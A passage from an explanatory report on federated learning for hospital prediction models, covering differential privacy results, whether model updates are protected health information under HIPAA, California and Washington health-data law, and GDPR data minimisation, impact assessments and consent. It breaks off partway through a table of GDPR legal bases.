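The heart-disease model lost less than two percentage points even with very strong protection. The image model lost almost 20 points at ε = 30, a setting that guarantees almost no privacy. But about two thirds of the images in this public collection show ordinary moles, so a program that always answered "mole" would score about 67%, better than the image model did even without noise. The experiment shows that noise can ruin training, but it is weak evidence of how well a carefully tuned image model would do. Cyffers gives a stronger example from everyday photographs, where the best model without privacy protection reaches about 90% accuracy and a fully private one with ε = 8 reaches 39.2%.

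Sharma and colleagues used registry data on 660,427 people in Sweden to predict who would have a heart attack or heart failure within four years. They divided the data by county among four sites, two of them on companies' cloud servers, and trained over the internet. They measured accuracy by the *AUC*, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to someone who went on to have such an event than to someone who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

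A small neural network had an AUC of 0.680 without added protection, 0.686 with homomorphic encryption, and 0.657 with differential privacy. Logistic regression, a simpler model, scored 0.663, 0.664 and 0.623. Differential privacy also reduced the proportion of future patients whom logistic regression identified from 20.4% to 1.8%. Lowering the risk score at which the model raises an alarm may recover some of that loss, because the model also raised far fewer false alarms with differential privacy.

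These results don't show how much strong privacy protection reduces a model's performance. The researchers set ε to 1 for the neural network but to 10,000 for logistic regression, which did worse even though an ε that high gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. The sites also added noise in each of 250 rounds. If every round used an ε of 1, simple addition puts the total ε at up to 250.

The running times are also hard to interpret. Training the neural network took seven seconds on pooled data, 10.5 hours with federated learning without added protection, and about 17.5 hours with either differential privacy or encryption added. But encrypting and decrypting an update took only 0.02 seconds, or about five seconds over 250 rounds, so the encryption calculations cannot explain the extra seven hours.

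Encrypted updates can be large. Sharma and colleagues' neural network had only 66 parameters, but its encrypted updates were 5.4 megabytes. Brännvall and colleagues fitted 3,591 parameters into 0.16 to 0.33 megabytes with the same type of encryption, so the size depends heavily on the software. They estimated that encrypting all 11.5 million parameters of their image model would take almost 460 megabytes per update, about ten times the size of the unencrypted parameters. Most hospitals could handle one update of that size, but hundreds of rounds would be a burden.

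Sharma and colleagues recommend homomorphic encryption for their project because adding noise harmed the predictions more than encryption slowed the training. This is reasonable if the main concern is an aggregator that might inspect the hospitals' updates, but encryption does not limit what the other hospitals, or later users, can learn from the combined model. Sharma and colleagues left combining encryption with noise for future work.

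### Who decides how much noise is enough?

Neither the GDPR nor HIPAA sets an acceptable value for ε, and the ICO's guidance on federated learning does not either. The ICO does note that differential privacy works better when the dataset includes many people.

NIST, the US standards institute, published its final guidelines on evaluating differential privacy in March 2025. Gary Howarth, a co-author, said at their release that there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness" and that organisations must decide each time. Howarth added that small groups tend to stand out and may need more noise, which is a problem for hospitals studying rare diseases.

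*A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025), a draft NIST report, proposes a public register of the differential privacy values that organisations have used and their reasons for choosing them. Altman and colleagues say that engineers currently rely on company blogs and shared spreadsheets, and that policy makers who cannot compare projects may accept weak protection or demand more than is realistic. A register would show which values are common, but those values may not be safe.

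Cyffers objects to treating the choice of ε as a weakness of differential privacy. Privacy risk is hard to judge with any method, and differential privacy at least gives a number that people can discuss. This is a good reply to anyone who would rather use no noise, since they are also choosing a level of risk, but without measuring it. However, it doesn't help a hospital work out which value of ε a regulator will accept.

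With a total ε of about 1 per patient and a very small δ, a hospital would have a strong case that its updates are anonymous, because the updates could hardly change what anyone believes about a patient. With a total ε of 8, the guarantee alone would not be convincing, and the hospital would also need attack tests.

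## Is a model update protected health information under United States law?

HIPAA restricts what an American hospital does with a model update only if the update is protected health information (PHI). If it is, the hospital can send it only as HIPAA permits, for example with the patients' authorisation or under a contract for the aggregator to work on the hospital's behalf. Federal rules do not seem to specify whether updates are PHI, so hospitals have to apply a definition written with medical records in mind.

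### Applying HIPAA's definition

To be *individually identifiable health information*, and so PHI in a hospital's hands, an update has to meet three conditions, set out in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*:

- a health care provider, health plan, employer or clearinghouse created or received it;
- it relates to a person's past, present or future health, care, or payment for care;
- it identifies the person, or there is a reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to do so.

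An update meets the first condition, because the hospital creates it. It probably meets the second, because the hospital calculates it from records of illness and treatment. The US health department, HHS, says in its de-identification guidance that PHI can take any form or medium, so being a list of weights doesn't exclude an update. Whether an update is PHI therefore depends on the third condition.

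According to HHS, a laboratory report is PHI, but a health plan's statement that its members' average age is 45 is not. A model update can resemble either. The gradient from the 68-year-old patient alone reveals the whole record, while weights that a hospital sends after many training steps on 3,000 patients are more like the average age.

The regulation lets a hospital determine that health information is not individually identifiable "only if" it uses one of two methods, *Safe Harbor* or *Expert Determination*. It is therefore risky for a hospital to skip both on the argument that its update was never identifiable and so needs no de-identification. The example of the average age doesn't show that a hospital can do this, because an average age of 45 would pass Safe Harbor.

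### Safe Harbor

Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 types of identifier of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members. They are:

- names;
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in that area;
- dates, except the year, and ages over 89;
- telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and internet addresses;
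- social security, medical record, health plan, account, licence, vehicle and device numbers;
- biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints;
- full-face photographs and comparable images;
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

The hospital must also have no *actual knowledge* that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient.

A list of weights has no field for any of these identifiers, but it can encode one. Suppose a hospital calculates a gradient from a single 98-year-old patient. The model predicts a 50% chance of readmission and the patient is not readmitted, so the gradient is 49 for the age weight and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing 49 by 0.5 gives the patient's age, 98, which is one of the listed identifiers because it is over 89.

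The hospital could reply that nobody would recognise 49 and 0.5 as an age. HHS's advice on free text gives this some support, since it tells hospitals to remove a listed identifier if it is "recognizable as an identifier". But HHS's advice on codes supports the opposite view. If a hospital scrambles a patient's record number with a standard mathematical function and no secret key, HHS still counts the result as an identifier, because a recipient could work out the original. A gradient that anyone can undo by division is no better protected. HHS also bars parts and derivatives of listed identifiers, such as a patient's initials, from de-identified data.

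The 68-year-old patient's age and sex are not on Safe Harbor's list of identifiers, and the three-day stay seems to be allowed too because it is a duration, not a date. Safe Harbor may therefore permit an update from which anyone can recover a patient's whole record, as long as that record contains no listed identifier.

The simplest way to use Safe Harbor is to apply it to the records before training. The hospital would record the 98-year-old as "90 or older", calculate each length of stay, and then delete the dates. HIPAA's Privacy Rule does not restrict de-identified records, so it should not restrict updates calculated only from them. In one example from Bottomly and colleagues, several academic hospitals train a fairly simple model on de-identified clinical data for research, and the framework recommends only an expedited review.

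Removing identifiers works well for a table with a few columns. It is harder for clinical notes, because the hospital has to find every identifier in the text. It is also harder for head scans, because a scan might count as a "comparable image" if someone can reconstruct a face from it. A model trained without exact dates also can't learn that readmissions rise in winter.

HHS explains that a hospital does not have actual knowledge merely because it knows of studies on re-identification, so the published attacks on federated learning would not by themselves rule out Safe Harbor. The hospital would have actual knowledge if someone told it that the aggregator had a method for identifying the patients, or if it knew that a record described a widely reported event, such as the birth of an unusually large number of babies at once.

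This gives hospitals a perverse incentive not to test their updates. A hospital that attacks its own updates and recovers the record of that birth can no longer rely on Safe Harbor, while one that never runs the test probably can. European regulators, in contrast, expect to see attack tests.

### Expert Determination

The other method suits updates better. A person with suitable knowledge of statistical and scientific methods must determine that the risk is "very small" that an *anticipated recipient* could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results, and HHS can ask to see them. HHS requires no particular degree and sets no numerical limit on the risk.

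Because the test concerns a particular recipient, the expert can consider who receives the updates and in what form. HHS accepts that an expert may approve codes made from PHI with cryptographic functions if nobody discloses the keys to the recipients. By analogy, an expert could approve masked or encrypted updates for an aggregator that cannot unmask or decrypt them.

HHS describes three conditions for identifying someone from a record without a name. The record must be distinctive, another source must contain the person's name, and there must be some way to match the two. With an update, the recipient first has to recover the record. A rough calculation shows how much depends on what the record contains:

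expected number of unique recovered records = patients × share recovered × share unique

Suppose an attack recovers 1% of the records of 3,000 patients, or 30 records. HHS cites an estimate that birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code together are unique for about 0.04% of US residents. If the records contain only these details, the expected number of recovered records that match only one resident is 30 × 0.0004 = 0.012. Full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code together are unique for more than half of residents, so with those details the expected number would be more than 15.

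The first figure is probably too low for real projects, because the division attack tends to recover the most unusual patients first, and they are more likely than average to be unique. Diagnoses also make a record more distinctive. HHS treats clinical details as less risky than birth dates because few public sources contain them, but that reasoning doesn't apply when the recipient is a neighbouring hospital that has treated some of the same people. An expert might reasonably approve an update for a university and reject it for that hospital.

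The expert also has to consider all the rounds together, because a hospital that trains for 100 rounds sends the aggregator 100 related updates. HHS warns that several releases may each be safe alone but identify someone when combined, so an expert should check new data against earlier versions.

HHS's guidance does not address whether membership inference counts as identifying someone. Most of its examples concern putting a name to a record, whereas an attacker using membership inference starts with the name. The regulation's test is whether a recipient could identify "an individual who is a subject of the information", and confirming that a neighbour is one of the hospital's HIV patients seems to fit those words. An expert would be wise to test for membership inference.

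### What an expert's file would contain

Suppose five hospitals train a readmission network over 50 rounds, with a university as the aggregator. HHS does not prescribe the contents of an expert's file, but for one of these hospitals it would need to cover at least:

- the expert's training and experience, including actual work on de-identifying health information;
- every input to the model, how the hospital prepared it, and which patients' records are easiest to identify;
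- every recipient, including the other hospitals and any cloud company, with what each one receives and what other information it could get;
- the network's design, starting weights, batch size, local training steps and number of rounds;
- the results of division, search and membership inference attacks on that exact set-up, for the most unusual patients as well as typical ones;
- the protections in use and, for differential privacy, the total ε per patient and the reason for choosing it;
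- who can read updates, change settings or supply training code;
- the expert's conclusion for each recipient, and when someone should look at it again.

Bottomly and colleagues supply much of the practical detail. They wrote their framework for general oversight in academic hospitals rather than for Expert Determination, but they ask for similar evidence, such as tests of whether a model memorises rare patients, documents showing why each person with access is qualified, and the software's privacy settings. They suggest choosing ε by training on similar public data first and taking the lowest value that still gives a useful model. They also note that the lead researcher may want to run custom code at other hospitals, which those hospitals may see as a threat to their data.

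Bottomly and colleagues classify linear models as low risk, which makes sense for a finished model because a linear model has little room to memorise anyone. The rating needs care when applied to updates, because the linear unit's update in the readmission example revealed the patient's whole record. They do recommend attack tests for linear models when the data are sensitive, and an expert should run these tests on the updates as well as on the finished model.

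An Expert Determination does not have to expire, but HHS notes that some experts set a time limit because technology and available information change. A short limit makes sense for model updates because attacks on them improved so much between 2024 and 2026. If the limit passes, HHS does not assume that updates already sent have become identifiable, but an expert has to reassess the risk of identification before the hospital sends more.

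### What HHS has decided about AI models

HHS came closest to addressing model weights in a proposal to change HIPAA's *Security Rule*. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons' commentary *Proposed HIPAA Security Rule Requires AI Governance*, the proposal treats the rule as covering electronic PHI in training data, prediction models and algorithm data that a regulated organisation maintains. LexBlog's *AI Meets HIPAA Security* (2025) gives the same interpretation.

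This suggests that HHS thinks a model can contain PHI, but it doesn't explain how to decide whether a particular model or update does. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) is only a proposal, and HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* confirms that the existing rule stays in force while HHS considers the changes.

Other federal plans do little to settle whether a model update is protected health information. Inside Privacy's *OMB Publishes 2026 Unified Agenda Signaling Upcoming Health Privacy and Interoperability Updates* (2026) lists notable HHS rules due that year, which cover matters such as data exchange and patients' access to their records, not model weights. HHS also asked for comments on AI in clinical care in December 2025, but The HIPAA Journal's *HHS Provides Update on its Artificial Intelligence RFI* describes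 a follow-up about speeding up adoption. HHS's guidance explains the same general de-identification standard that appears in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the government's online copy of the regulation.

A detailed article by the law firm Morgan Lewis on using health data for AI mentions no enforcement case or pending federal bill about model weights, which is weak evidence that none exists. The legal status of updates remains open. The firm warns against assuming that synthetic data (artificial records generated to resemble real ones) are de-identified, because someone might be able to reverse-engineer the process that produced them. The same caution makes sense for model updates.

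### How this differs from the GDPR

HIPAA doesn't govern what a university does with an update it receives if the university is neither a covered entity nor a contractor of one. Under the GDPR, the university would have its own duties if the update were personal data in its hands.

The two laws also differ on whose ability to identify patients counts. A European hospital has to take its own patient files into account, whereas an expert under HIPAA considers whether the anticipated recipient could identify patients. HIPAA also lets a hospital keep a secret code for re-identifying its own de-identified records, as long as the code is not derived from information about the patient. The same update could therefore be de-identified under HIPAA and still be personal data under European law.

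US and EU law are closer in how they treat the recipient. Under both HIPAA's Expert Determination method and the Court of Justice's *SRB* judgment, whether data are identifiable depends on what a particular recipient could realistically do to identify someone. HIPAA's "very small" risk standard and the European draft's "insignificant" risk standard may lead to similar results, although no authority has compared them for model updates.

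Once an update is de-identified, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts its use or disclosure. HHS does not require a contract that forbids re-identification, though the expert may rely on one as an extra safeguard. Without such a contract, the university could pass the update to a company that the expert never considered. If a hospital or its contractor identifies someone from de-identified information, it becomes PHI again. If an unrelated company does so, HIPAA doesn't apply to the company, but state law may. The GDPR also exempts anonymous data, but the data can become personal again for anyone who gains a realistic means of identifying the patients.

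### California

California's legislature considered naming model weights in its main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), but decided against it. A June 2024 version of the bill, AB 1008, listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks" among the formats in which personal information can exist. Industry groups objected that weights are mathematical values that contain no personal data, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008* (2024). The bill's author replied that AI models can reproduce their training data, and that a business could use a language model to compress people's information and send it to a buyer.

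The final text refers instead to "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". Digital Policy Alert's *Amendment to the Definition of Personal Information* records that it has been in force since 1 January 2025.

The change makes it harder to argue that weights are themselves personal information, but it does not exclude them. The listed formats are only examples, and they include compressed and encrypted files. A gradient from which one patient's record can be recovered is rather like a compressed file. In any format, the information must still identify a particular person or household, or be reasonably linkable to one.

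Francis, Do and Gray point out in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that the law does not define "systems", which could mean a model together with the software around it. They also cite a legislative analysis suggesting that a business could comply with a deletion request by filtering what its system outputs. Such filtering would not protect a patient whose record an aggregator recovers directly from the weights. They found that a 2024 letter on the bill from the state's privacy agency did not settle whether a model itself contains personal information.

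A language model trained on discharge summaries fits the new wording if it can reproduce sentences about identifiable patients. A readmission model fits less well, because it outputs a patient's risk only after someone enters that patient's details.

Most hospital projects will not have to resolve this, because of the exemptions. As set out by FindLaw, the CCPA does not apply to:

- PHI collected by a covered entity or business associate (HIPAA's term for a contractor that handles PHI) under HIPAA's rules, or medical information governed by California's own medical privacy act;
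- health care providers governed by that act and HIPAA covered entities, to the extent that they maintain, use and disclose patient information in the same way as medical information or PHI;
- business associates, to the same extent;
- information de-identified under HIPAA's standard and derived from patient information that an organisation regulated by HIPAA, the state act or the federal rules on human research originally collected, created, transmitted or maintained;
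- information collected, used or disclosed in research that follows the applicable ethics, privacy and security rules.

The CCPA also imposes duties mainly on for-profit businesses. It covers those that have annual revenue above $25 million (adjusted over time), that buy, sell or share the information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such information (California Legislature, 2024). Many hospitals and universities do not meet this definition.

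A for-profit aggregator could still have a problem if a hospital assumes that weights are never PHI and sends it updates without using either HIPAA de-identification method. If the updates turn out to be linkable to patients, the company can't use the exemption for information de-identified under HIPAA's standard. It would have to show that another exemption applied, such as the one for research. An Expert Determination would therefore protect the aggregator as well as the hospital.

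California also forbids any business or other person to re-identify, or try to re-identify, patient information covered by the de-identification exemption. The ban, in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), has exceptions, including one for treatment, payment and health care operations carried out by a covered entity, or by a business associate on the covered entity's written instructions. Even an aggregator not bound by HIPAA could break this law by attacking de-identified updates to identify the patients. Information that is re-identified also loses the exemption.

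### Washington

The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) covers *consumer health data*, meaning personal information that is linked or reasonably linkable to a consumer and identifies the person's past, present or future health. It applies to any organisation, for-profit or nonprofit and of any size, that decides why and how to handle such data and either does business in the state or aims its products at people there. It excludes tribal nations, government agencies, and contractors handling the data for those agencies.

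The act also covers health information that an organisation infers from other facts, including by machine learning. If a shop used purchases to predict that a particular customer was pregnant, the prediction would be consumer health data. The organisation must connect the inference to a consumer, so not every health model is consumer health data. Nobody can learn anything about a particular person from a weight of 0.50 in a readmission model unless they can extract a record from the model or link it to a patient in some other way.

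The HIPAA-related exemptions in the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.373.100* apply to kinds of information, so a hospital is not exempt simply because it is a hospital. They cover:

- information that meets HIPAA's definition of PHI;
- information de-identified under HIPAA's rules and derived from health care information listed in the exemptions;
- information that originates from exempt information and is mixed with it so that the two are indistinguishable, if a HIPAA covered entity or business associate, a health care provider or facility, or a federally regulated substance-use programme maintains it;
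- information used only for public health purposes described in HIPAA's rules, and *limited data sets*, a partly stripped form of patient records, if handled as those rules require;
- personal information governed by the federal statute behind HIPAA's privacy rules, and collected, used or disclosed under it.

Separate exemptions cover information handled under Washington's own health care records law and identifiable information in federally regulated research.

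The act matters most when a project includes a company outside HIPAA. Suppose a smartwatch maker joins the five hospitals and trains on its Washington customers' heart rhythms for its own purposes. Its records are not PHI, so it can't use the HIPAA exemptions for its updates. If an update is reasonably linkable to a customer and reveals something about that customer's health, the company needs consent to share it, unless sharing is necessary for a service the customer requested. This consent must be separate from any consent to collect the data. If a customer asks for deletion, the company must also notify everyone it shared the data with.

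The company could avoid these duties by meeting the act's own definition of de-identified data, which is stricter than HIPAA's in some ways. It must not be reasonably possible to use the data to infer information about an identifiable consumer. The company must also publicly promise not to re-identify the data, and it must bind every recipient by contract. The act also excludes certain research in the public interest if an ethics board or similar body oversees it and finds the privacy safeguards reasonable.

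The exemption for mixed information may not apply when the aggregator averages the company's updates with the hospitals'. The smartwatch data did not originate from exempt information, and a university acting as aggregator may not be one of the organisations the exemption names.

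## Does keeping records at each hospital satisfy data minimisation?

Keeping records at each hospital limits who can access them, which is part of what data minimisation requires. It doesn't change how many records the project uses or how much each one contains. Each hospital still has to justify both for its own training, even if its model updates turn out to be anonymous.

### The duty in Europe and the United States

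Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR (Regulation (EU) 2016/679) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The UK has the same wording, and the ICO tells organisations to work out the minimum they need, hold no more than that, and be able to demonstrate it. Data can also be too limited to be adequate. For example, a readmission model trained only on patients' ages would use very little data, but it would probably be too inaccurate to help anyone.

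HIPAA has a similar *minimum necessary* rule. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reproduces the text, which requires "reasonable efforts" to limit PHI to the minimum that the purpose needs. The rule covers a hospital's own use of its records as well as disclosures and requests, and it binds business associates too. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* lists six exceptions:

- disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, or a provider's requests for treatment purposes;
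- disclosures to the patient;
- uses or disclosures that the patient has authorised;
- uses or disclosures needed to comply with HIPAA's Administrative Simplification Rules;
- disclosures to HHS that the Privacy Rule requires for enforcement;
- uses or disclosures that other laws require.

The treatment exception to HIPAA's minimum necessary rule probably doesn't help a hospital that trains a model, because it covers disclosures and requests, not a hospital's use of its own records. The exception for uses that patients have authorised could help. The GDPR has no such exception, so a European hospital has to minimise data even when every patient has consented. An American hospital can also avoid the rule by de-identifying its records before training, since the rule applies only to protected health information.

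A hospital may use whole medical records under HIPAA, for example to train a language model on clinical notes, but its policies must say so and the entire record must be "specifically justified" as reasonably necessary, according to the standard quoted in Network for Public Health Law's *The HIPAA Minimum Necessary Rule in the Age of Data Modernization* (2025). When a researcher asks a hospital to disclose records, HHS lets the hospital rely, where reasonable, on suitable documents from an ethics board to determine how much is necessary. In a federated project the hospital may disclose no records, so it would be safer for it to decide for itself what to train on.

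### What the design reduces

The case for federated learning is strongest when the alternative is a central database, because the aggregator receives only parameters and nobody has to create a second copy of every patient's data. Bürgler (2025), in *Federated Learning: a Tangible Solution for GDPR Compliance?*, argues that avoiding this duplication supports data minimisation under Article 5(1)(c) and reduces the risk of someone combining unrelated data and using them for a new purpose.

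For *The potential of federated learning for public health purposes*, Lieftink, dos S Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven specialists in federated learning and seven in the GDPR in April and May 2021. Five of the 14 then joined a panel discussion. The experts agreed that federated learning preserves data minimisation better than traditional methods do, because the central server receives only what it needs to update the model. All of them thought it also helped with *storage limitation*, the GDPR's rule against keeping personal data for longer than necessary.

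This is useful evidence of how specialists saw the technology in 2021, but few of them could judge both the technology and the law. Six of the seven GDPR experts had no experience of federated learning, and six of the seven federated learning experts had no experience of the GDPR. Only a few of those interviewed mentioned that a model might memorise its training data. The interviewees were also comparing federated learning with pooling data, so their agreement does little to show whether a particular project uses more data than it needs.

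Keeping records at each hospital limits how many patients a single breach can expose, but it does not necessarily reduce the average number exposed. Suppose five hospitals with 3,000 patients each can either copy their records to one central server or train on a separate server in each hospital, and every server has a 1% chance of a breach in a given year. The central server has a 1% chance of exposing all 15,000 patients, an average of 150 patients a year. With five servers, each breach exposes only 3,000 patients, but any of the five can be breached, so the average is still 150. The chance of at least one breach rises to 4.9%.

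Federated learning therefore makes the worst-case breach much smaller but doesn't necessarily reduce the expected number of patients affected. A central database might attract more attackers, which would favour federated learning, but it might also have better security staff than a small hospital. According to the European Union paper on federated learning, one breach is very unlikely to affect all the training data, but attackers can look for the weakest participant.

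### What stays the same

In a footnote to its passage on minimisation, the European Union paper acknowledges that federated learning "does not influence the amount of training data" that each participant uses locally. If the five hospitals each train on 40 variables for 3,000 patients, they use 600,000 entries in total, whether or not they pool the records. If 15 variables are enough, they can cut this to 225,000 entries, a reduction of 62.5%.

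Fewer variables also make the updates safer, because nobody can recover a patient's postcode from an update if the hospital never trained on postcodes.

The records may also be copied or moved. Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani (2026), in *Anonymization, accountability, and access*, interviewed 19 experts who had worked on federated health data networks. They report that data holders convert their datasets into a common format before anyone can analyse them, which can mean making another copy inside the hospital. One interviewee recalled an ethics approval stating that AI developers would not access the data, which caused trouble later when people wanted to look at some of the data or move them temporarily. Kogut-Czarkowska and Shabani still count data minimisation as an advantage of federated networks, but they don't accept "data never leaves" as an accurate description.

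Some arguments for federated learning could lead hospitals to use more identifiable data. Bürgler counts being able to train on raw personal data, without first anonymising or pseudonymising them, as a benefit for hospitals. Raw data may improve the model, but that is a poor reason to leave names or patient numbers in a training file. Predicting readmissions doesn't require names, and the GDPR gives pseudonymisation as an example of how to put data minimisation into practice.

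### Choosing among 40 variables

Suppose the five hospitals have listed 40 variables that might help predict readmission. Before training, each hospital should write down:

- why each variable might matter clinically, and the least detailed form that would work, such as age in years instead of a date of birth;
- which patients it will include, and why the model needs them;
- which years of admissions it will use, since older records may describe treatments that doctors no longer give;
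- who can open the training file, and when the hospital will delete it.

This review will eliminate some variables without training a model. The hospitals can get evidence about the others from an *ablation*, which means retraining the model without a variable and measuring how much worse it performs on patients left out of training. The table gives invented results, measured by the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

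| Variable removed | AUC | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.720 | |
| Kidney function | 0.698 | Keep |
| Marital status | 0.720 | Drop |
| Date of birth | 0.720 | Drop |
| Age in years | 0.720 | Keep |
| Need for an interpreter | 0.719 | Investigate further |

The model can infer age from the date of birth, so age appears useless in this table. Removing both lowers the AUC to 0.691. The hospitals should therefore keep one of them, preferably age, because it identifies a patient less precisely. To avoid removing both by mistake, they can remove the least useful variable, retrain the model, and then test all the remaining variables again.

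This ablation takes a lot of computing. Working down from 40 variables to one could take 40 + 39 + … + 1 = 820 training runs. Sharma and colleagues needed 10.5 hours to train their small federated network on Swedish registry data. At that rate, 820 runs would take almost a year. Every federated run also sends out more updates, which gives an attacker more information to exploit and weakens any differential privacy guarantee. It would usually be better for one or two hospitals to run the ablation locally, perhaps removing variables in groups, and share only the conclusions.

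Ablation is also awkward because a hospital has to process a variable to show that it is unnecessary. A sensible compromise is to run the test on a sample of patients and then build the full training file with only the variables that proved necessary.

The need for an interpreter shows why the average isn't enough. Suppose 60 of a hospital's 3,000 patients need one, and 20 of those 60 are readmitted. The model identifies 14 of the 20 with the variable and 8 without it. If the hospital has 600 readmissions in total, the six additional patients are only 1% of them, so the overall AUC barely changes. Flores Ceballos, Cagigas Villar and López Tejerina (2026), in *Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act*, describe a real example from Parkinson's disease research, where two voice measurements mattered especially in certain groups of patients.

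With only 20 readmissions in the group, the difference could also be due to chance. The hospital would want to repeat the training from different random starting weights and see whether the other four hospitals get similar results.

Even a clear ablation result doesn't settle whether a variable is "necessary" under Article 5(1)(c), because the article sets no minimum gain in accuracy. If a psychiatric diagnosis raises the AUC by 0.002, someone has to decide whether that gain justifies using such sensitive information. The decision will be more credible if the hospitals agree on a threshold before they see the results.

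### Checking records that nobody can see together

Data minimisation conflicts with data quality in a federated project. Suppose four hospitals record length of stay in days and the fifth records it in hours. Someone looking at a pooled table would notice almost immediately. When the records stay at each hospital, the fifth hospital's updates would make the model worse, and the others might not know why.

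The GDPR experts whom Lieftink and colleagues interviewed were particularly worried about this problem. The European Union paper agrees that checking quality is harder without central access, and says that projects need special procedures for it. One is to exchange summary statistics, which would make an error obvious if, for example, four hospitals reported an average stay of about 6 and the fifth reported 144.

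These statistics are further disclosures, and the hospital has to justify them too. An average over 3,000 patients reveals very little, but a maximum age of 98 describes one person. Test results can also describe one person, for example if a hospital reports that the model failed for its only patient on dialysis. *Federating European REgistries for Stroke* describes a network that withholds any output based on fewer than 10 people. This is a good rule, but it doesn't stop someone from learning about one patient by comparing the outputs for two larger groups. If a hospital reports an average stay of 6.000 days for 3,000 patients, and then 5.962 days after removing one of them, that patient stayed about 120 days.

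The European Union paper also suggests judging a site's data by whether its update improves the combined model. The aggregator would normally have to see that site's update separately, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. The hospitals could instead test the combined model on their own patients and report only a score. Poor scores would show that something was wrong, but not necessarily which hospital had caused it.

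Another suggested check compares statistics across sites and rates those with similar statistics as more trustworthy. This could easily penalise a hospital for having different patients. For example, a rural hospital's data might be mistaken for errors because its patients are older, even though training the model requires data from such patients.

European law will soon put more pressure on developers to check their data. As Flores Ceballos and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act requires the training data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also examine the data for bias. These requirements were postponed and now apply from 2 December 2027 to some high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products such as medical devices.

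Checking for bias may require information that the model doesn't need, such as patients' ethnicity. A hospital could keep this information out of the training file and use it only to test the model. Flores Ceballos and colleagues also support documenting how each hospital obtained its data, which helps others spot problems without seeing any records.

### Matching patients across sites

When sites hold different facts about the same patients, they have to find out which patients they share before they can train a model. Suppose a hospital has 3,000 heart-failure patients, a biobank has genetic data on 50,000 people, and 400 people are in both. If the hospital sent the biobank a list of these patients, it would reveal the diagnoses of 2,600 people whose records the project can't use.

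*Private set intersection* is a family of cryptographic methods for finding the patients that organisations have in common without exchanging the full lists. In one version, each organisation scrambles its patient numbers with its own secret key and sends them to the other, which scrambles them again. The order of scrambling does not affect the result, so a patient on both lists ends up with the same code.

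Here is a toy version. To scramble a number, raise it to the power of the key, divide by 23 and keep the remainder. The hospital's key is 3, the biobank's is 5, and a shared patient has the number 4:

- Hospital first: 4³ = 64, which leaves 18. The biobank then calculates 18⁵, which leaves 3.
- Biobank first: 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12. The hospital then calculates 12³, which leaves 3.

Real systems use enormous numbers, so that nobody can work out the keys.

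The method protects people who are on only one list, but at least one organisation still learns which patients are on both, and that can be sensitive. If the second organisation were an HIV clinic instead of a biobank, the hospital could learn which of its patients had attended the clinic. Matching also requires identifiers that training does not, so the organisations should replace them with random codes once they have found the 400 patients. They should also leave everyone else out of the training files.

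### Data protection by design and impact assessments

Article 25 of the GDPR requires *data protection by design and by default*. A controller must build safeguards such as data minimisation into a project when planning it and while running it. By default, it must process only the data necessary for each purpose. This limit applies to the amount of data, the extent of the processing, how long the controller keeps the data, and who can access them.

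Federated learning helps most with limiting access. It can also shorten how long data is stored by avoiding a central database, but each hospital still has to delete its training file. It does not reduce the amount of data, which depends on choices such as those about the 40 variables.

Article 25 also takes account of the state of the art and the cost of a safeguard. Hospitals that know their updates may leak information would therefore struggle to justify leaving out a cheap protection such as secure aggregation. The ICO says that protecting against the risks identified in an assessment helps organisations meet the design duty.

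A *data protection impact assessment* is a written analysis that a controller must complete before any processing likely to put people at high risk. Article 35 specifically requires one for large-scale processing of health data. It gives no number for "large-scale", but five hospitals training on 15,000 patients' records would probably qualify. The European Union paper suggests that a federated design can help a project pass the assessment's proportionality test. Jacquemin (2026), in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*, concludes that controllers will still have to carry out an assessment in most cases.

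The assessment must contain at least four things, and the federated design supplies only part of each:

- *A description of the processing and its purposes.* Besides the training rounds, this should cover the training files, the quality statistics and any matching of patients, which are easy to leave out of a diagram that shows only updates.
- *An assessment of necessity and proportionality.* The hospitals can explain here why they don't need a central database, but they also need the reasons and ablation results for their variables.
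- *An assessment of the risks to patients.* This is the place for attack tests on the updates, including tests on the most unusual patients.
- *The measures that address those risks.* Federated learning is one of them, alongside access controls, deletion dates and any added noise or encryption.

Article 35 allows one assessment to cover similar operations with similar risks, so the five hospitals could share most of the text. A small clinic with a few very recognisable patients would still need to assess its own risks. The GDPR also calls for controllers to review the assessment when the risks change, for example if developers who were meant to have no access to records ask to see some.

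For now, hospitals have to follow Articles 5, 25 and 35 of the GDPR as they stand. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that disagreements within the largest political group paused the European Parliament's negotiations on the proposed changes to the regulation.

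## Is patient consent needed, and what happens when a patient withdraws?

A hospital does not always need patients' consent to train a model on their records, but it does need a legal basis, even if only the model's parameters leave the hospital, because training is itself a use of the records. The legal basis also affects what patients can do about the model if they later change their minds.

### Two conditions under the GDPR

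A hospital's legal basis for training has to come from Article 6 of the GDPR, and its exception to the ban on using health data from the conditions in Article 9. Three routes are realistic for most hospitals:

| Route | Article 6 basis | Article 9 condition | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Consent | Explicit consent | A free choice that the patient can reverse |
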